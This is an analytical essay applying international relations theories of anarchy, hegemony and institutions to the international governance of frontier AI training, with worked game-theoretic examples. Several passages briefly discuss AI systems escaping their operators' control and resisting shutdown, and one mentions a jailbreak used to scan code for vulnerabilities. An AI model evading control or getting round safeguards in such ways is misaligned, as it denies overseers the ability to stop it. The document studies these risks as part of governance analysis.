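# Routes from anarchy to hierarchy in international governance of powerful technologies

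## Anarchy, hierarchy and authority between states

International governance is how states with no common government make and uphold rules among themselves. It includes treaties, courts, inspection agencies and standards bodies. It also covers the question of what states should do about a technology that one of them could use to harm or dominate the rest. States faced that question with nuclear energy in 1945 and face it now with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

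A developer trains such a model by running many thousands of chips in data centres for weeks or months. Suppose experts in several countries conclude halfway through that the run is dangerous. Who could order the United States, China or the developer to stop it, and why would they obey?

A firm's own government has some authority over it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic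 complied even though it thought the order mistaken. Siddiqui's *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the company considered the flaw behind the order minor and argued that competing models shared it. However, the order rested on export controls and covered access to finished models, not training.

A halt to training would have a weaker legal basis, even inside the United States. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the firms involved did not act, officials would realistically have to go to court. The leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on model controls and audits in September 2026, but Arnold & Porter's *What's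 In A Name?* (2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. California's governor has proposed binding state orders to disable dangerous models and halt their training, which would stay in force even while a company appeals. According to a November 2026 report in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan, these are recommendations that the legislature has yet to turn into law. A federal statute would need 60 votes in the Senate to pass, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to survive a veto, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

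Nobody holds even this much power over the American or Chinese government. The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind states, but the United States and China can each veto them.

### Why anyone obeys

Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule. An actor may fear punishment (coercion), calculate that obeying serves its interests (self-interest), or believe that the rule ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). Because legitimacy in this sense is the actor's belief, an unjust rule can still be legitimate.

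The reasons for obeying matter because they affect when compliance stops. Where people obey only from fear, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and enforcement, and poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. People who obey from self-interest don't need to be watched, but they comply only as long as they think it benefits them. An actor that sees an authority as legitimate can obey even an order it dislikes. Most real cases mix the three reasons, and outsiders cannot see motives directly. Anthropic's compliance would fit any of them, since it faced legal penalties, had a business to protect, and may have thought that a lawful order binds a company that disagrees with it.

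### The basic terms

In the study of international relations, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states that can issue and enforce binding commands. States without a common ruler still trade, sign treaties and keep most of them, so anarchy does not mean disorder. For example, the International Court of Justice can rule against a state, and the Security Council can in theory enforce the ruling, but *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) reports that the Council had never done so as of 2008.

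Authority is a recognised right to command, which those under it treat as a reason to comply. A tax office has authority over a firm, while a hacker who holds the firm's files to ransom has only power. Hooghe and colleagues (2017), in *International Authority*, add that authority always covers a specified range of actions and that a right to leave does not cancel it. The second point bears on the argument over British membership of the European Union, in which some defenders of membership held that Parliament had lost nothing because its sovereignty remained intact. Hooghe and colleagues agree with the opponents of membership that the Union exercised authority over Britain, though this does not settle what Britain should have done about it.

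Hierarchy is a relation in which one party holds authority over another on at least some matters. It comes in degrees, so a state might follow a protector's lead on defence but not on taxes. Anarchy and hierarchy can therefore exist side by side. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, calls it a fallacy to infer that every relation within the international system is anarchic because the system as a whole is. Hurd goes further, arguing that once states accept even one international body as legitimate, the system contains an authority and "anarchy" is the wrong word. The word still fits for those who define anarchy as the absence of a legitimate authority that can also enforce its decisions.

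A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and uphold rules for other states, by force, payment or consent. The United States did this in Western Europe after 1945 with troops and money.

States delegate when they grant defined powers to a body that acts for them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, states have given an international organisation the power to inspect sites on their territory. This grant distinguishes delegation from a promise. Bradley and Kelley cite a UN convention on migrant workers whose first 71 articles set out what states promise to do. The convention then sets up a committee, whose authority each state can accept to a greater or lesser extent.

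States pool authority when they decide jointly under a rule that can bind a member even if it is outvoted. Some amendments at the International Monetary Fund take effect over a member's objection once 85 per cent of the voting power supports them. Scholars often conflate pooling with delegation, as Abbott and Biersteker (2024) complain in *Soft Pooling*, and Bradley and Kelley count pooling as a form of delegation. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, give a good reason for keeping them apart. States delegate to reduce the difficulty of cooperating, which grows as an organisation takes on more members and tasks, while pooling depends on whether they will give up the national veto. An agency can have a large expert staff and still be unable to act when one government objects.

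A supranational body makes decisions that bind its member states, and sometimes firms inside them, without needing each state's consent to each one. The 1951 treaty that founded the European Coal and Steel Community used the word "supranational" for the Community's executive, the High Authority.

States often grant authority to international bodies. Hooghe and colleagues measured the authority of 76 international organisations between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 29 dealt with three or fewer of the study's 25 policy fields, so a body responsible for a single technology would not be unusual. They found only two formal dissolutions, but their sample leans towards established bodies with permanent staff, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a fragile new body would last.

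### A scale of authority

"A global authority for AI" could mean anything from an annual meeting to an armed inspectorate. The steps below are ordered roughly by how much states give up, from least to most.

| Step | What the body may do | Example | Applied to a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Bring governments together to talk | G7 summits | Governments discuss the run and may ask for a halt |
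| Common standards | Write rules that states or firms can adopt | International Accounting Standards Board | The body publishes tests that a developer should pass before continuing |
| Inspection | Enter sites and check what states declare | Chemical weapons inspections | Inspectors visit the data centre and report what they find |
| Binding rules | Issue commands that members have agreed in advance to obey | Security Council resolutions on peace and security | The body orders a halt, and the host government must carry it out |
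| Ownership of the technology | Hold and run the plant itself | The American proposal of 1946 for an atomic authority | The body operates the data centre and decides for itself to stop |
| Enforcement by force | Compel those who disobey | Military measures under the UN Charter | States acting for the body seize or disable the data centre |

A body need not take these steps in order. The Security Council can authorise war but owns no industry. A body that owns an industry has less need for force to control its own operations, because it can decline to start the machines. It would still need some way to deal with a state that secretly built a rival plant.

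How much authority a power gives a body also depends on the rules around it. The accounting board is a private organisation whose standards would be optional if the European Union did not require its member states to follow them. Bradley and Kelley treat the legal effect of a body's decisions and its independence from governments as two separate measures of how much authority states have handed over. An inspectorate that needs a government's permission for each visit has much less authority than one that can arrive unannounced.

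### Why a powerful technology makes the problem harder

Suppose two rival states agree to halt frontier AI training for a year. If both comply, each loses a year's progress but neither falls behind. If one continues in secret, it may gain a lead that the other cannot close. States in this position care about relative gains, meaning what they gain from a deal compared with what their rivals gain. Unlike a state cheated over fishing quotas, which can retaliate next season, a state cheated over a decisive military technology may be unable to retaliate.

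This fear also affects how states see steps that might lead to an agreement. Wiblin favours tighter controls on chip exports to China partly because he thinks they would strengthen the United States' position if it ever sought an AI treaty. The Chinese government could see the same controls as an attempt to stay ahead. Firms face a similar problem because, as Colgan and colleagues note, commercial incentives push them to put advances before safeguards.

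Dual use is a further difficulty, because the same capability serves peaceful and hostile ends. According to Siddiqui, the June 2026 order arose from a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that let users scan code for vulnerabilities. Such scans help security teams patch software and help attackers break into it. To prevent the hostile use, an authority would have to extend its control to ordinary commercial work, well beyond anything a government would label a weapon. The wider its control, the more states and firms would have to give up.

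Checking compliance is also difficult. Colgan and colleagues list the physical location of a runaway AI system among the main obstacles to shutting it down, and they cite two recent events in which backup generators kept data centres running after the grid connection failed. According to Al Bayan, the Californian proposal concedes that models already deployed on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. A government would face these problems even on its own territory, with its own police, and a foreign inspector would have fewer powers. A large training run is probably easier to find than a stray copy of a finished model, because it needs so much hardware running at once, but an inspector would still have to establish what the hardware was computing.

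Poor verification weakens any promise to stop. It especially weakens coercion, if Hurd is right that fear works badly when the enforcer is not watching. An authority over a technology that is hard to observe would have to rely more on members who want the rules kept, or who at least think them legitimate.

### Three routes to a single authority

A hegemon might impose authority on other states. The realist school of international relations, whose best-known theorist is Kenneth Waltz, assumes that states compete for survival under anarchy. Grewal notes in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* that some have imagined escaping anarchy through an overarching coercive authority or a global hegemon, but that realists generally think such an escape is infeasible.

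A leading state might instead offer the others protection, order or access to something valuable in return for accepting its rules. In the political scientist G. John Ikenberry's summary, *Hierarchy in International Relations* (Lake, 2011) describes hierarchy as this kind of bargain, with forms that differ in how much sovereignty the weaker states sign over. In an AI version, the leading state might let other countries use advanced models if they agreed to inspections and did not train their own.

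Rough equals might also agree to set up an authority over themselves. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined individuals doing this, each handing nearly all powers of self-defence to a common ruler. Their consent to creating the authority does not determine how it will rule afterwards. Hurd classes Hobbes's society as based on coercion, because fear drives people into it and the threat of punishment keeps them obedient.

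In practice the routes overlap, and governments have good reason to describe an imposition as a bargain. Looking at what happens to a state that refuses helps to tell them apart. Under imposition it is punished, while under a bargain it only misses out on the benefits offered. Among equals, its refusal can end the scheme or leave the others to go ahead with a smaller one.

### Five questions for every case

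The historical cases differ in period, technology and membership, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. The Security Council is the closest thing to a body that could order a state to stop a training run, and it serves here as an example of how to apply the questions.

1. Who was bound? Every member of the United Nations has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The obligation falls on states, so the Council would normally reach an AI firm through the firm's government.
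2. What could the authority do without fresh consent? On matters of peace and security it can issue binding resolutions, impose economic sanctions and authorise military force.
3. Could members refuse or leave? Five permanent members can veto a decision. The others have no such right, and the UN Charter has no article on withdrawal.
4. Who enforced its decisions? Member states did, with their own money and troops, because the Council has no standing army.
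5. What did the strongest state do? The United States helped to design the Council, joined it and kept a veto for itself.

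## Realist accounts: authority imposed by a strong state or forced by a threat

Realism explains international politics chiefly by the distribution of power among states, so realists would have expected the main victors of 1945 to keep a veto in the Security Council. Realists disagree about how much authority can exist under anarchy. Kenneth Waltz thought states would block any would-be ruler, while Robert Gilpin thought one state sometimes wins the power to set the rules, usually through war. Other writers have asked whether fear alone could make states merge.

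### Why anarchy persists

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz compares states to firms in a market. No single firm sets the price, but the price constrains every firm. Anarchy similarly constrains states, although none of them designed it. His main prediction assumes only anarchy and states that want to survive.

A state has no higher authority to protect it, so it must defend itself, which Waltz calls self-help. It therefore watches how strong its neighbours are becoming. If one of them looks able to dominate the rest, the others balance against it by building up their own forces or forming alliances. Waltz expects weaker states to join the weaker coalition when they can choose, because the stronger one could end their independence. Resistance therefore grows as a state gets closer to dominating the others. Anarchy persists even if nobody values it, because each state refuses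 to be ruled by another.

This can happen without states understanding it. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, rebuilds the argument from six assumptions, including that states adapt to their surroundings by trial and error. He adds that the more a state's surroundings shield it from its own mistakes, the less it learns. This may be why secure states sometimes ignore realist advice for decades.

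Waltz applied the same reasoning to world government. A new central authority would need enough resources to hold its members together, and it would struggle to get them in a world with few common loyalties. Control of it would also be extremely valuable to any state. He therefore thought the prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war. An AI authority with its own data centres and the right to close everyone else's would raise the same worry, since a state that captured it might dominate the others without an army.

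Modern European history fits balance-of-power theory. Coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler when each came close to dominating the continent. The theory fits other periods and regions less well. Rome absorbed its Mediterranean rivals, and the kingdom of Qin had conquered the other major Chinese states by 221 BC. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues examined eight premodern and non-European cases in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007) and found that balancing often failed. Balancing is a form of cooperation, and each threatened state would prefer to leave the effort to the others.

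The decades after 1991 also pose a problem for Waltz, because most rich states stayed allied to the United States after its main rival had collapsed. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), an essay on a history blog, starts from the puzzle that a large group of countries is not behaving as neorealism, Waltz's branch of realism, predicts. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz accepted that a theory no longer applies once its conditions have changed, but he argued that they had not changed because states still lived under anarchy. He expected states to balance against American power eventually, but conceded that the theory could not predict when. China's military growth may be the balancing he had in mind, but his prediction is hard to refute because it has no date.

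### Rule by the strongest

Gilpin agreed that international politics was "a recurring struggle for wealth and power", but in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) he argued that its winners govern for a while. The state that emerges dominant from a great war writes rules on territory, trade and diplomacy to suit itself. Other states follow them partly because of its prestige, by which Gilpin meant a reputation for power that lets a state get its way without fighting. He treated prestige as the international counterpart of authority. In Hurd's terms, however, such obedience owes at least as much to fear and self-interest as to legitimacy.

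The dominant state's position then erodes as its technology spreads to rivals, the cost of policing the system rises, and a challenger outgrows rules that other states wrote. The dominant state can raise more revenue, shed commitments or attack while it still has the advantage. Gilpin called the resulting contest a hegemonic war, after which the winner sets new rules. His examples include the Thirty Years' War and the two world wars.

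Nuclear weapons make this route to authority far more dangerous, because a war between the leading states could destroy what they were fighting over. A large enough technological lead might let a state impose its authority without such a war. But a rival that expected this lead would have a motive to attack before the state gained it.

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger asked why the slump of the 1930s was so deep and lasted so long. He argued that a stable world economy needed one state to lead by keeping its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, lending abroad in bad times and supplying cash in a panic. Britain had done these things before 1914 but could no longer afford to. The United States had the money, but it raised its tariffs in 1930 and its foreign lending largely stopped.

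Political scientists generalised the argument into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that open and orderly international rules depend on a dominant state and decay as it declines. Stephen Krasner tested the trade version in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976). He divided the years since 1820 into six periods and found that the distribution of power explained the openness of trade in three of them. The interwar years were one of the exceptions, because the United States was strong enough to lead but did not. The theory therefore also needs to explain why a strong state chooses to use its strength.

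Later evidence is also mixed. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, noted that a "new protectionism" supported the realist view that a weaker United States would mean a less open world economy. Yet governments completed a major round of trade liberalisation in 1979 and founded the World Trade Organization in 1995. In response to the theory that order requires a hegemon, Duncan Snidal argued that a small group of states could supply it together, and Robert Keohane argued that institutions could outlast the hegemon that built them. Modern trade has had only two clear hegemons, Britain and the United States, which is too few to settle whether one is necessary. The evidence does suggest that maintaining rules is easier than creating them, so a technology that has no common rules yet faces the harder task.

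### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Suppose that there is no hegemon and two states are considering a deal that would leave both better off. Grieco argues that either might still refuse, because a partner that gains more today could be a stronger enemy later. His formula for the value of a deal to a state is:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco expects k to be higher for adversaries than for allies, and higher for security than for trade, but never zero.

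If V is 3 and W is 5, the gap is 2 and U = 3 − 2k. At k = 1 the deal is worth 1 to the state, and at k = 1.5 it is worth nothing. Above 1.5 the state refuses, although it would gain 3 units by accepting. The gap adds to the rival's score, so if the rival's own k is also 1.5, it values the deal at 8.

The rival can therefore make a concession and still gain. If it hands over half a unit, the gains become 3.5 and 4.5, and the other state refuses only when k exceeds 3.5. If it hands over a whole unit, both gain 4 and k no longer matters. So between two states, a concern for relative gains cannot by itself block an agreement whose benefits they can measure and divide evenly. That concern becomes an obstacle when the benefits are hard to divide, forecast or observe. The benefits of sharing AI research would probably be hard to handle in all three ways, because neither side could tell in advance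 who would make better use of what it learned.

Grieco writes that a state will decline a deal if its partner gains more, but Lieshout shows that the formula allows a state to accept some of these deals. In his example, a state gains 25 and its partner 60, with k at 0.7. The result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. His more important objection is that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does, however much it resents the terms.

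Lieshout's objection changes the value of refusing the deal. If refusal means an arms race in which each side loses 10, the deal has to beat −10 instead of zero, so the state accepts the 3-and-5 split as long as k is below 6.5. But if the state expects to win the race, gaining 10 while its rival loses 10, refusal is worth 10 + 20k, which is more than the deal offers at any value of k. A government's forecast of the race can therefore matter more than its feelings about its rival, and two governments that both expect to win will not agree.

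The formula does not explain what determines k. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, draws on the political scientist Robert Powell to argue that whether states care about absolute or relative gains is the wrong question. A simple repeated game can show that cooperation benefits states in the long run, but it cannot refute a realist who rescores the payoffs as relative gains. Powell argued that concern about relative gains depends on the military situation. States worry about a gap in gains when a rival could use it to attack successfully, and worry much less when war would do the attacker too much harm. If he is right, defences that make an attack unrewarding would also make unequal deals easier to accept.

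### Mearsheimer's case against institutions

Mearsheimer (1994) argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions have little independent effect on whether states fight, although they might seem to solve some of these problems by measuring gains and catching cheats. In his view, the most powerful states design institutions to suit themselves, so the rules mostly reflect the existing distribution of power. His example is NATO, the US-led alliance against the Soviet Union. He credits the long peace in Europe to the balance between the two superpowers and sees NATO as the form that American power took. He also thinks that cheating is a greater obstacle in military affairs than in trade.

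Two replies to Mearsheimer concentrate on American behaviour. Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would invest in expanding institutions if institutions do not matter. They found it hard to accept Mearsheimer's explanation that American policymakers dislike realism and find institutionalist ideas more congenial. Ruggie (1995) pointed to American policy on the United Nations, NATO and European unification, where policymakers pursued their own institutional aims against the opposition of realists.

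Both replies make it hard to dismiss institutions as irrelevant, but they do less to show that an institution can restrain a great power that wants to break its rules, since a state might fund an institution simply because it is useful. A frontier AI body could be useful for inspecting smaller countries, for instance, and still be unable to stop a training run in the United States or China. Mearsheimer's argument is weakest where states lack information about one another, because an inspectorate can provide that information without having any power over them.

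### States that unite against an enemy

Realists also have an explanation for the rare cases in which states give up their independence without being conquered. In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker describes a federation as a bargain between politicians. Some want to govern a larger territory but are too weak to conquer it, or find conquest distasteful, so they offer terms instead. Others accept because they face an outside military or diplomatic threat, or see an opportunity they could not seize alone. Riker thought a federation required both the offer and the outside threat or opportunity.

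Riker's condition is hard to test because almost every state has an enemy, so a determined historian could find a threat behind any union. He also concentrated on federations that had formed. Those cases can show that threats often accompany union, but not how often threatened states stay separate.

States give up much less by forming an alliance against an enemy than by forming a union, so Parent (2011), in *Uniting States*, treats unions as "balancing coalitions of last resort". Allies can desert each other when the fighting starts, but members of a union cannot easily leave because they have given up separate armies and foreign policies. This makes a union a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever broke it.

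In Parent's theory, the threat has to be "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". If the threat is mild, an alliance is enough, and if it is overwhelming, states may surrender or make separate deals before they can unite. A threat with a clear end date does not justify a permanent merger. A state that feels safer than its neighbours will hold out for better terms or stay away. Even a threat that meets these conditions will not produce a union unless leaders who favour one persuade the people who could block it.

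Schwartz (2019), in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, disputes Parent's claim to have covered all the relevant cases, because Parent omits the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in 1958. Syrian leaders sought the merger partly because they feared domestic rivals, including the communists, so Schwartz explains it through domestic politics. The case is evidence that external threats are not the only cause of union. However, Syria left in 1961, ending the union, so fear of domestic rivals may be enough to create a union but too weak to hold it together.

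A worldwide authority would face a more basic obstacle under Riker's and Parent's theories, because it would have no outside enemy. The United States and its allies might pool their AI programmes against China, and China might do the same with its own partners. Both moves would fit the theories but would leave the world with two authorities.

### When states are a danger to one another

John Herz and Daniel Deudney consider a danger that comes from the states themselves. Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which one state arms for protection, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he argued that people accept a political unit because it protects them, so a weapon that defeats this protection undermines the unit. Gunpowder had done this to castles and walled towns, and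 larger territorial states took their place. Bombers and nuclear weapons could pass over any frontier, so Herz concluded that the territorial state was losing its purpose as well.

He revised this conclusion in 1968. The technology had made states vulnerable, but nothing had replaced them. New states had multiplied as empires broke up, nationalism remained strong, and nuclear powers were reluctant to use their weapons.

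Deudney gives a fuller version in *Bounding Power* (2007). His central variable is how much violence actors can do to one another, and how quickly, which depends on technology and geography. When armies move slowly, a state has time to find allies and recover from defeats, so anarchy is dangerous but bearable. Anarchy becomes incompatible with security once any of several states could destroy the others within hours. Deudney favours arrangements in which members restrain each other and no one commands them all, because a world ruler with a monopoly of force could itself destroy its subjects. He takes the early American union as a model.

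The nuclear record only partially supports Deudney's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union shared an extreme danger for four decades and responded mainly by building more weapons, until the world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. They also signed treaties that capped and later reduced their arsenals, and accepted some inspection, but they never came close to a union. Because Deudney's claim is about what security requires, governments can ignore the requirement for a long time without refuting him, but his claim also can't be used to predict that they will act before a catastrophe.

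Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, offers a reason why restraint tends to be partial. In his model, states can limit their arms, but only up to a "war constraint", beyond which one of them would rather attack than live with the status quo. A state that spends heavily on deterrence also gets less out of peace, which makes war look better, so its rival needs still more arms to deter it. This spiral can begin even if neither side misreads the other's intentions. A treaty can slow the spiral, but cutting arms too deeply would make an attack tempting.

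Unlike Deudney, Waltz argued that nuclear weapons made anarchy safer, since no gain from conquest could be worth the retaliation. His argument depends on each side being sure that its own weapons would survive a first strike. Deterrence might hold without any common authority if each leading state could still retaliate whatever its rival's AI models could do. But if advanced AI could find hidden submarines or disable command systems, the trailing state could lose its protection, and the leader would know that its rival had a reason to strike first.

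### Predictions for a technology that two rivals lead

None of these writers built his theory around frontier AI, so the predictions below extend their arguments. The predictions assume that two hostile states are well ahead of everyone else.

| Account | What the rivals would do | When a common authority might form |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Build separate systems and compete for allies | Not while both can remain independent |
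| Gilpin | The leader writes the rules, and the challenger contests them as it catches up | After one side wins a decisive victory |
| Kindleberger | Each leaves the costs of common order to the other | When one state is both able and willing to bear them |
| Grieco | Reject lopsided deals | When they can split the gains evenly, or both expect to lose from a race |
| Mearsheimer | Create a body that suits them both and ignore it when it doesn't | Only in name, since power would stay with the two states |
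| Riker and Parent | Unite their own camps against the other | When both face a lasting outside threat in equal measure |
| Deudney | Remain in danger even if one pulls ahead | When they accept restraints on each other, possibly too late |

Most of these accounts imply that a single authority is unlikely while the race is close. They disagree about what would happen if one state gained a large lead. Gilpin's theory implies that the leader could become powerful enough to impose rules, while Waltz's implies that other states would combine against it first. The history of balancing suggests that either could happen. Rapid change would probably favour the leader, because coalitions take time to form.

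AI might also provide the outside enemy that Riker's and Parent's theories require. Both governments would have a reason to unite if they came to believe that AI systems escaping human control threatened them equally. But Parent's conditions are hard to meet. The government with the stronger models may believe that it can control them, and so see less of a threat than the other does. A single accident may frighten both sides without convincing them that the danger will last. And an AI system that one state could turn against the other would be a weapon as well as a common enemy, so each government would want the other to give it up first.

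## Institutionalist accounts: authority that states agree to create

Institutionalists ask why states so often fail to achieve the gains they could make by following common rules. Their best-known argument, in Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), accepts most realist assumptions, including that states are rational and selfish. Keohane argues that such states would still build institutions, because bargaining and monitoring one another would otherwise take too much effort. Other writers explain how a leading state might win consent to its authority, and what happens after states give powers to a body that acts for them.

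### What institutions do for selfish states

The economist Ronald Coase argued that when one party's activity harms another, private bargains can solve the problem if legal rights are clear, everyone knows the facts and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane explains this with the example of a paint factory whose soot lands on a neighbouring laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its clothes indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, leaving both $5,000 better off.

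None of these conditions holds between states. Keohane therefore inverts Coase's argument and explains institutions as attempts to supply some of the missing conditions. A standing organisation gives governments a place to meet, a staff and a set of agreed principles, so each further deal is easier to negotiate than the first. It also groups related issues, so a government can concede on one in return for a concession on another. Once a trade agreement exists, a single discriminatory tariff breaches the whole agreement, and other members may retaliate.

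Keohane thinks the most important function of international institutions is to provide information. He compares a state considering an agreement to the buyer of a used car. Sellers know which cars are defective and buyers don't, so buyers offer less for every car, and the owners of good cars keep them. Governments likewise discount a promise when they cannot judge how serious it is, so some deals that would benefit everyone never happen. Keohane infers that secrecy puts governments at a disadvantage. A government with no hidden AI training run would find it hard to prove this to a rival, but opening its data centres to inspectors would help.

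Keohane wrote that governments value their autonomy so highly that it is "usually impossible to establish international institutions that exercise authority over states". In his account, the members punish violations, and the institution helps them detect cheating and coordinate their response. His theory therefore explains consultation, common standards and inspection better than it explains a body that can order a state to stop.

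### When a promise holds without an enforcer

The prisoner's dilemma shows why information matters. Suppose two states agree to pause frontier AI training. In each round, each state gets 3 points if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only one round, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 point instead of 3.

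The result can change if the two states expect to keep interacting indefinitely. Each can comply until the other cheats, and then cheat in every later round. Whether this threat deters cheating depends on the discount factor, δ, which measures how much a state values the next round compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now.

Call the payoff for cheating alone T, for mutual cooperation R and for mutual cheating P. Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). A state therefore complies if:

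δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Keohane's own example has payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which give the same threshold.

Suppose that cheating stays hidden for three rounds. The cheater collects 5 three times before the punishment begins, so the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 0.79. With ten hidden rounds, it rises to about 0.93. A government with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep an agreement if inspectors exposed cheating after one round, but would break it if they took three. Inspectors can thus make an agreement possible even if they have no power to punish.

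This reasoning fails when one successful cheat wins a lasting advantage. Suppose the cheater gets W in every later round instead of P. The threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − W), which is 0.67 if W is 2 and 0.95 if W is 2.9. If W is more than R, the cheater gains both now and later, so no degree of patience is enough. Two governments that think the first to build a superintelligence will dominate the other are in this position. To keep them from cheating, inspectors would have to discover a secret training run early enough for the other side to stop it or catch up before it produced the advantage.

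A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because a state that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too. But δ depends on whether a state expects the relationship to last, as well as on its patience. A government that discounts the future by 5 per cent a round, but sees an even chance that the contest will end after each round, has an effective discount factor of 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. That is too low for the agreement to survive even if cheating is exposed immediately.

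Keohane's evidence comes mainly from economic relations, where a cheated state can usually recover. The United States followed the monetary rules agreed at Bretton Woods for some years after they had begun to restrict it, then broke them on 15 August 1971. Japanese fishermen generally complied with a North Pacific fisheries convention. These cases show that states sometimes obey rules that disadvantage them, but they are much weaker evidence that states would obey a rule against building a decisive weapon.

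### Small groups that replace a hegemon

Institutions also cost money, and according to hegemonic stability theory, a dominant state will pay for them. In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), Duncan Snidal argued that a small group of states could share the cost, and that a hegemon's decline might even leave the group better off.

A common good, such as a shared early-warning system, might cost 12 in total and be worth 3 to each of ten states. No state would buy it alone, because it would lose 9. If any five split the cost, each pays 2.4 and has a net gain of 0.6, but four would only break even. Each of the five therefore has a reason to stay, because if it left, the other four would gain nothing by continuing.

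The other five states get the full 3 without paying. Every state would rather be one of them, so the ten could waste years arguing over who should contribute. If six states share the cost instead, each gains 1, but any one of them could leave and gain 3 while the remaining five kept paying. The group can solve this problem by charging for access if it can exclude states that don't pay. For example, Keohane notes that only members of the International Energy Agency are entitled to oil under its emergency sharing scheme.

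Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation could survive a hegemon's decline, but they thought Snidal had defended the claim badly, and they offered a different model. Bailin (2001) gives a possible real example in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, arguing that a group of great powers replaced the United States as the hegemon of the world economy in the mid-1970s. These powers were mostly American allies, however, and the United States remained the largest of them, so their record is weak evidence that rivals could do the same.

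Five states can pay for the early-warning system and protect ten, but a halt to AI training fails if a sixth state has the chips and keeps training. The agreement therefore has to include every state that could finish the dangerous model. There may be only two such states at first, which makes bargaining simpler, but either can then wreck the agreement alone.

### Authority as a contract with a leading state

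David Lake's theory explains why one state might take control of another's decisions instead of cooperating with it as an equal. Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, places security relationships on a scale from alliances to empires and explains a state's choice among them by two costs. The first is the expected cost of opportunism, the harm a partner could do by exploiting the relationship. An ally might desert in a crisis, drag its protector into a war or leave it to pay for everything. Tighter control reduces this risk by leaving the partner fewer decisions to make. But it raises the second cost, the cost of governing, because the leading state has to supervise its partner and either pay it to submit or coerce it.

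The invented figures below show how the two costs work against each other.

| Relationship | Expected cost of opportunism | Cost of governing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Protectorate | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Empire | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Here the leading state would choose a protectorate. If the partner were half as dangerous, the expected cost of opportunism would halve. The totals would then be 6 for an alliance, 6.5 for a protectorate and 13 for an empire, and the leading state would choose an alliance. If the partner were three times as dangerous, the totals would be 31, 19 and 18, and the leading state would choose an empire.

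Lake illustrates the theory with Europe after 1945. Western European governments depended on American protection and had little reason to desert, and ruling them from across an ocean would have been expensive, so the United States settled for an alliance. The Soviet army already occupied Eastern Europe, where many people would have left the Soviet camp if they could, so the Soviet Union built an informal empire. The comparison also shows a limit of the theory, which explains what a leading state wants whether or not the weaker state agrees.

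Consent matters more in *Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009), which treats authority as an exchange of order for compliance. The order includes protection from attack and some assurance that others will keep their promises. Such authority needs no earlier law or world constitution, because it lasts as long as both sides keep up the exchange. *Hierarchy Amidst Anarchy* (Weber 1997) similarly argues that self-interested states sometimes give up part of their sovereignty to get assurances that a looser arrangement could not provide.

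Lake also explains why such arrangements spread across regions. Bases that protect one country can protect its neighbours at little extra cost. Once several states accept a leader's authority, their support also makes it easier to punish a state that does not. In 1964 the Organization of American States voted for mandatory sanctions on most trade with Cuba, which helped the United States present its own campaign as a common policy. A leading AI state might hope for similar support against a country that refused inspections. But it would have authority only over states that accepted a follower's role, and China would be unlikely to do so.

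### Testing the bargain with defence spending

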